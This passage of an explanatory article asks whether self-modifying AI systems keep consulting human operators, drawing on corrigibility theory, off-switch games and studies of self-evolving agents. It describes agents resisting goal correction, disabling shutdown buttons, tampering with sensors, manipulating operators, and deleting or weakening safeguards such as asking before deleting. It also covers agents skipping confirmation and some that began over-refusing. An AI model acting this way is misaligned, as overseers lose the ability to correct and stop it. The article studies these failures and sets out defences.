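Here π′ measures how quickly the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's information, and the second is the expected loss from being overruled at random. When the robot is certain, σ² is zero and only the loss remains, so any chance that the human will wrongly overrule it is a reason not to ask.

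It is sometimes reasonable for a system not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A designer also can't ensure useful deference by making the system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions were worth proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

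This game has no penalty for asking. Counting interruption and delay, as the earlier cost rule does, would give the system more reason to act alone.

### When the system misunderstands what people want

The argument for asking also assumes that the system is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's error in the system's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the tank's program assumes that the owners care only about temperature, electricity and bacteria. The operator tells it not to run Sunday's cleaning because of the new chemical. Nothing in the program's model could make the cleaning harmful, so the program will treat the operator's instruction as a mistake. If the program gives harm a probability of zero, repeated objections will not raise that probability.

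*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want can always do better than one that obeys every order literally. But its performance suffers if it misjudges what they care about or how often they err. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but lean towards obedience.

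*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together ensure that a system which learns people's preferences will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system has access to what the human has observed. The second condition fails when consultation is most useful, because the operator has information about the chemical that the program lacks. The system might still behave well, but this proof wouldn't guarantee it.

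Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that the human in their game is the only source of information about what is best. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### Keeping a goal and accepting correction

A system that can rewrite itself might also change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out which kinds of agent would do so. Suppose the tank's program scores 1 for each hour in which the water is within a degree of 30, and 0 otherwise. Each future hour counts 1 per cent less than the one before, so a perfect record from now on is worth 100. Its expected total is 90. The program then finds that it could replace its goal with one that scores 1 every hour whatever the temperature.

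| Type of agent | How it judges the change | Value of changing the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at each future time | 100 | It changes its goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its later actions won't change | 90, the same as not changing | It may do either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account how its later actions will change | Less than 90, because it would have no reason to control the heater | It keeps its goal |

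Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent which starts with the best policy for its goal will make only modifications that are equally good by that goal. The result assumes that the agent can foresee what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out tampering with the measurements. A program whose goal is a thermometer reading of 30 degrees could keep that goal and still interfere with the thermometer.

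Keeping a goal can conflict with accepting correction. Suppose the owners realise that they should have asked for 25 degrees, and an operator tries to change the goal. A realistic program judges the change by its present goal. Water at 25 degrees would score 0 instead of 90, so the program has a reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem with realistic agents. They add that such an agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, or to stop learning new values, if it expects that activity to lower its score. Similarly, a realistic program would keep its rule for consulting the operator only if it expected the answers to help with its present goal.

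A designer could instead set the goal as "hold the water at whatever temperature the operator has chosen". The operator could then change the target without conflicting with the goal. But the program would score best if the operator chose a target that was easy to hold, such as the temperature of the surrounding air, so it could raise its score by influencing the choice.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. At a minimum, it should:

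- tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably help
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report them
- preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems

The last condition matters most for a consultation rule. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than a specification of everything people value, because people with different values can all want a system they can correct.

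Soares and colleagues tried to design a utility function for a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent values shutdown less than normal operation, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it values shutdown more, it has a reason to get someone to press it. They examined a way to balance these incentives by giving the agent, when someone presses the button, a utility adjustment that exactly makes up for what it expected to gain by continuing. The agent then has no reason to give up anything to change the chance of a press.

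But the adjustment also removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the tank's program is choosing between two rewrites of its code. The second would save a little electricity but leave the heater running after someone pressed the button.

| | Rewrite that keeps the button working | Rewrite that disables it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 100 | 101 |
| Value of the outcome if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
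| Adjustment if somebody presses it | 100 | 1,101 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 100 | 101 |

The second rewrite scores higher whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however large the damage. An agent indifferent to intervention won't give up even a tiny saving to preserve the operator's ability to intervene. The same would be true of an agent indifferent to whether the operator answered its questions.

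The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" rejects simply adding penalties for deception or for disabling the shutdown button, because the agent would still have a reason to search for something the penalties didn't cover. It concludes that no design known at the time met all of the paper's conditions.

One of the original requirements was that the agent shouldn't cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement, on the grounds that people may want an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. This matters for consultation because an honest report of a fault often makes the operator more likely to stop the system, so a strict ban on causing shutdown would discourage such reports.

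### What happens when agents update themselves

Today's agents don't work out their goals in this way, but researchers have measured what happens when agents based on language models update their own memory, instructions or tools. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about asking.

The researchers built a simulated computer service in which an agent clears entries that appear out of date, though some are still in use. The agent's instructions contained four safeguards, one of which was to ask the owner before deleting anything. For three of the language models tested, that rule alone was enough to prevent harm. In each round, the researchers proposed removing one safeguard. An automatic test compared the old and new instructions on 40 tasks and accepted the change only if the success rate rose by a statistically significant amount.

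When agents had only three steps per task, the safeguards used up steps the agents needed for the work. One model solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100 per cent with none. The test accepted the deletion of the asking rule in 15 of 20 cases.

With a fourth step, the safeguards no longer reduced the success rate. To make asking lower the rate again, So and colleagues had the owner fail to answer on some tasks. None of six runs lost its protection when this didn't reduce the success rate, but all six did when it reduced the rate by 15 percentage points. An operator who ignores questions may therefore teach a self-improving system to stop asking them.

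Larger tests made the problem worse. At that same cost, all six runs kept the rule when tests had 20 tasks, but all six deleted it when tests had 40. The larger test was more likely to detect the real gain from deleting the rule, but the harm was harder to detect because other safeguards still prevented most of it.

This overlap can hide a loss of protection for a long time. In a second environment, where agents could misuse other people's passwords, one set of instructions lost three safeguards and still led to misuse in only 2.5 per cent of runs. With a weaker model, the same instructions led to misuse in 57.5 per cent of runs.

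The researchers made most of these deletions. When a language model was free to rewrite the instructions, it seldom deleted a whole safeguard but did weaken some checks. In three other test environments, So and colleagues also found that strong models avoided the harms being tested. The experiments show that selection for task success can remove a rule for asking a human, but not how often this happens in practice.

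*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let personal-assistant agents revise themselves in response to ordinary requests and feedback, then compared them with unchanged copies on new tasks. The revised agents completed more tasks (47.2 per cent, compared with 35.7) but failed 43.9 per cent of the safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agents would pass and the revised ones would fail. Across all the candidate tests, the revised agents failed about 32 per cent and the unchanged ones about 24 per cent. Some of the failures occurred because agents, after feedback that rewarded completeness or speed, wrote themselves standing instructions that they later treated as permission to skip confirmation.

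Other studies measured how often a system refuses harmful requests. Refusing differs from asking, but both are restraints that can hinder a task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that a coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent after it had stored strategies from earlier work in its memory. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9 per cent. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates for models from three families fell from between 96 and 99 per cent to between 70 and 75 per cent after 500 steps of self-training. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents at first followed their safety training but drifted away from it as they learned from experience.

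The decline can be sudden. In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer-service agent behaved acceptably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn good ratings. By round 60, its safety score had collapsed. A monitor looking for a slow trend would have given little warning.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety fell even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. Adding past refusals to their memory made them safer, but they also began refusing requests they should have accepted. A system that learned to consult its operator from stored examples might similarly ask too often.

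Some experiments on self-modification don't measure these effects. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for example, kept its self-modifying coding agents in isolated containers but did no dedicated safety audit of the later versions.

### Holding the rule in place

One response is to train the model to value human control. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has said that the company's most advanced systems should be subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft code Microsoft published for its models in September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used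 the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

A model trained this way might consult people in situations that no rule covers. But the studies of refusal suggest that later updates can weaken behavior learned in training, so a self-modifying system also needs protection that doesn't depend on the model. The table lists three kinds.

| Protection | Example on the tank | Main weakness |
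|---|---|---|
| Code the system can't write to | A separate device blocks heating above 60 degrees until the operator confirms what is in the tank | It covers only the situations its designers thought of |
| Advance approval of certain changes | The program may adjust its gains within set ranges, but needs permission for any other change | Small approved changes can add up |
| Outside audit | An engineer regularly tests whether the program still asks | The engineer may find a fault only after it has done harm |

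*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends that a self-improving agent should never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent built along these lines. Its limits are in a core program that the agent can't change. If a revision produces an unusually large gain, the core holds it for review, since the gain may come from a scoring error. People normally approve new scoring programs too, but in autonomous mode three automatic checks replace human approval. The protection still depended on the quality of the code people had written, and two of the scoring programs had flaws that the agent could exploit for a whole round before anyone fixed them.

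So and colleagues tested the same idea on the asking rule by making only that rule impossible to edit. All six runs stayed protected even though the other safeguards disappeared, but the success rate fell by 5 percentage points.

A protected rule can still become useless if it depends on code that the system can change. Suppose a rule on the tank requires the program to ask whenever the estimated risk of a ruined batch exceeds 1.7 per cent. If a revision lowers the estimate from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the rule stays in place but no longer makes the program ask. A milder version of this occurred in work by So and colleagues, where one agent kept its protected safety text but gained an unprotected tip that discouraged extra account checks. It is safer to base the rule on something the program can't revise, such as a temperature reading from a separate thermometer. This fits Carey's argument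 that a system should obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if its model of human preferences is wrong. The Simplex architecture protects its monitor for a similar reason.

### Permission for planned changes

Regulators face the same problem when a product changes after they have approved it. In the United States, a 2022 law lets medical device makers get advance authorisation for planned changes, including software changes. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration asks for a plan that sets out the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

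A similar plan for the tank might let the program change its gains by up to 20 per cent after a day of tests, while keeping the old gains as a backup. A new form of control rule would need the operator's permission. The plan should not cover changes to the consultation rule, because the program could then use one approval to avoid asking for the next.

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. A safety component in a district-heating network would normally count as high-risk. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, but it doesn't require the systems to recognise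 missing knowledge and ask for it.

The EU has postponed these requirements. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The main obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to systems built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope.

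### Auditing the accumulated changes

Advance approval usually involves comparing each version with the one before it, which can miss a slow decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a loss of 1 per cent per generation, which is easy to overlook, compounds to about 40 per cent after 50 generations. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) similarly notes that when edits weaken different safeguards, no single edit reveals the full loss of control. An auditor should therefore compare the current system with the last version that a person fully reviewed, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

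The auditor also needs to test what would happen if a safeguard failed. A gate tested by So and colleagues removed each remaining safeguard in turn and accepted a revision only if the others still prevented harm. In the password experiment, none of the six runs with this gate ended unprotected, compared with five of six under a gate that checked only task success. The stricter gate did not reduce the number of completed tasks there, but it lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points in the three-step version of the other experiment. It also did not detect when a language model weakened the wording of a safeguard without removing it.

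For the tank, the auditor could run the program in a simulation with a blank delivery record and check that the program asks what is in the tank before heating it to 70 degrees. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the owners switch to a different language model, even if nobody has changed the rule.
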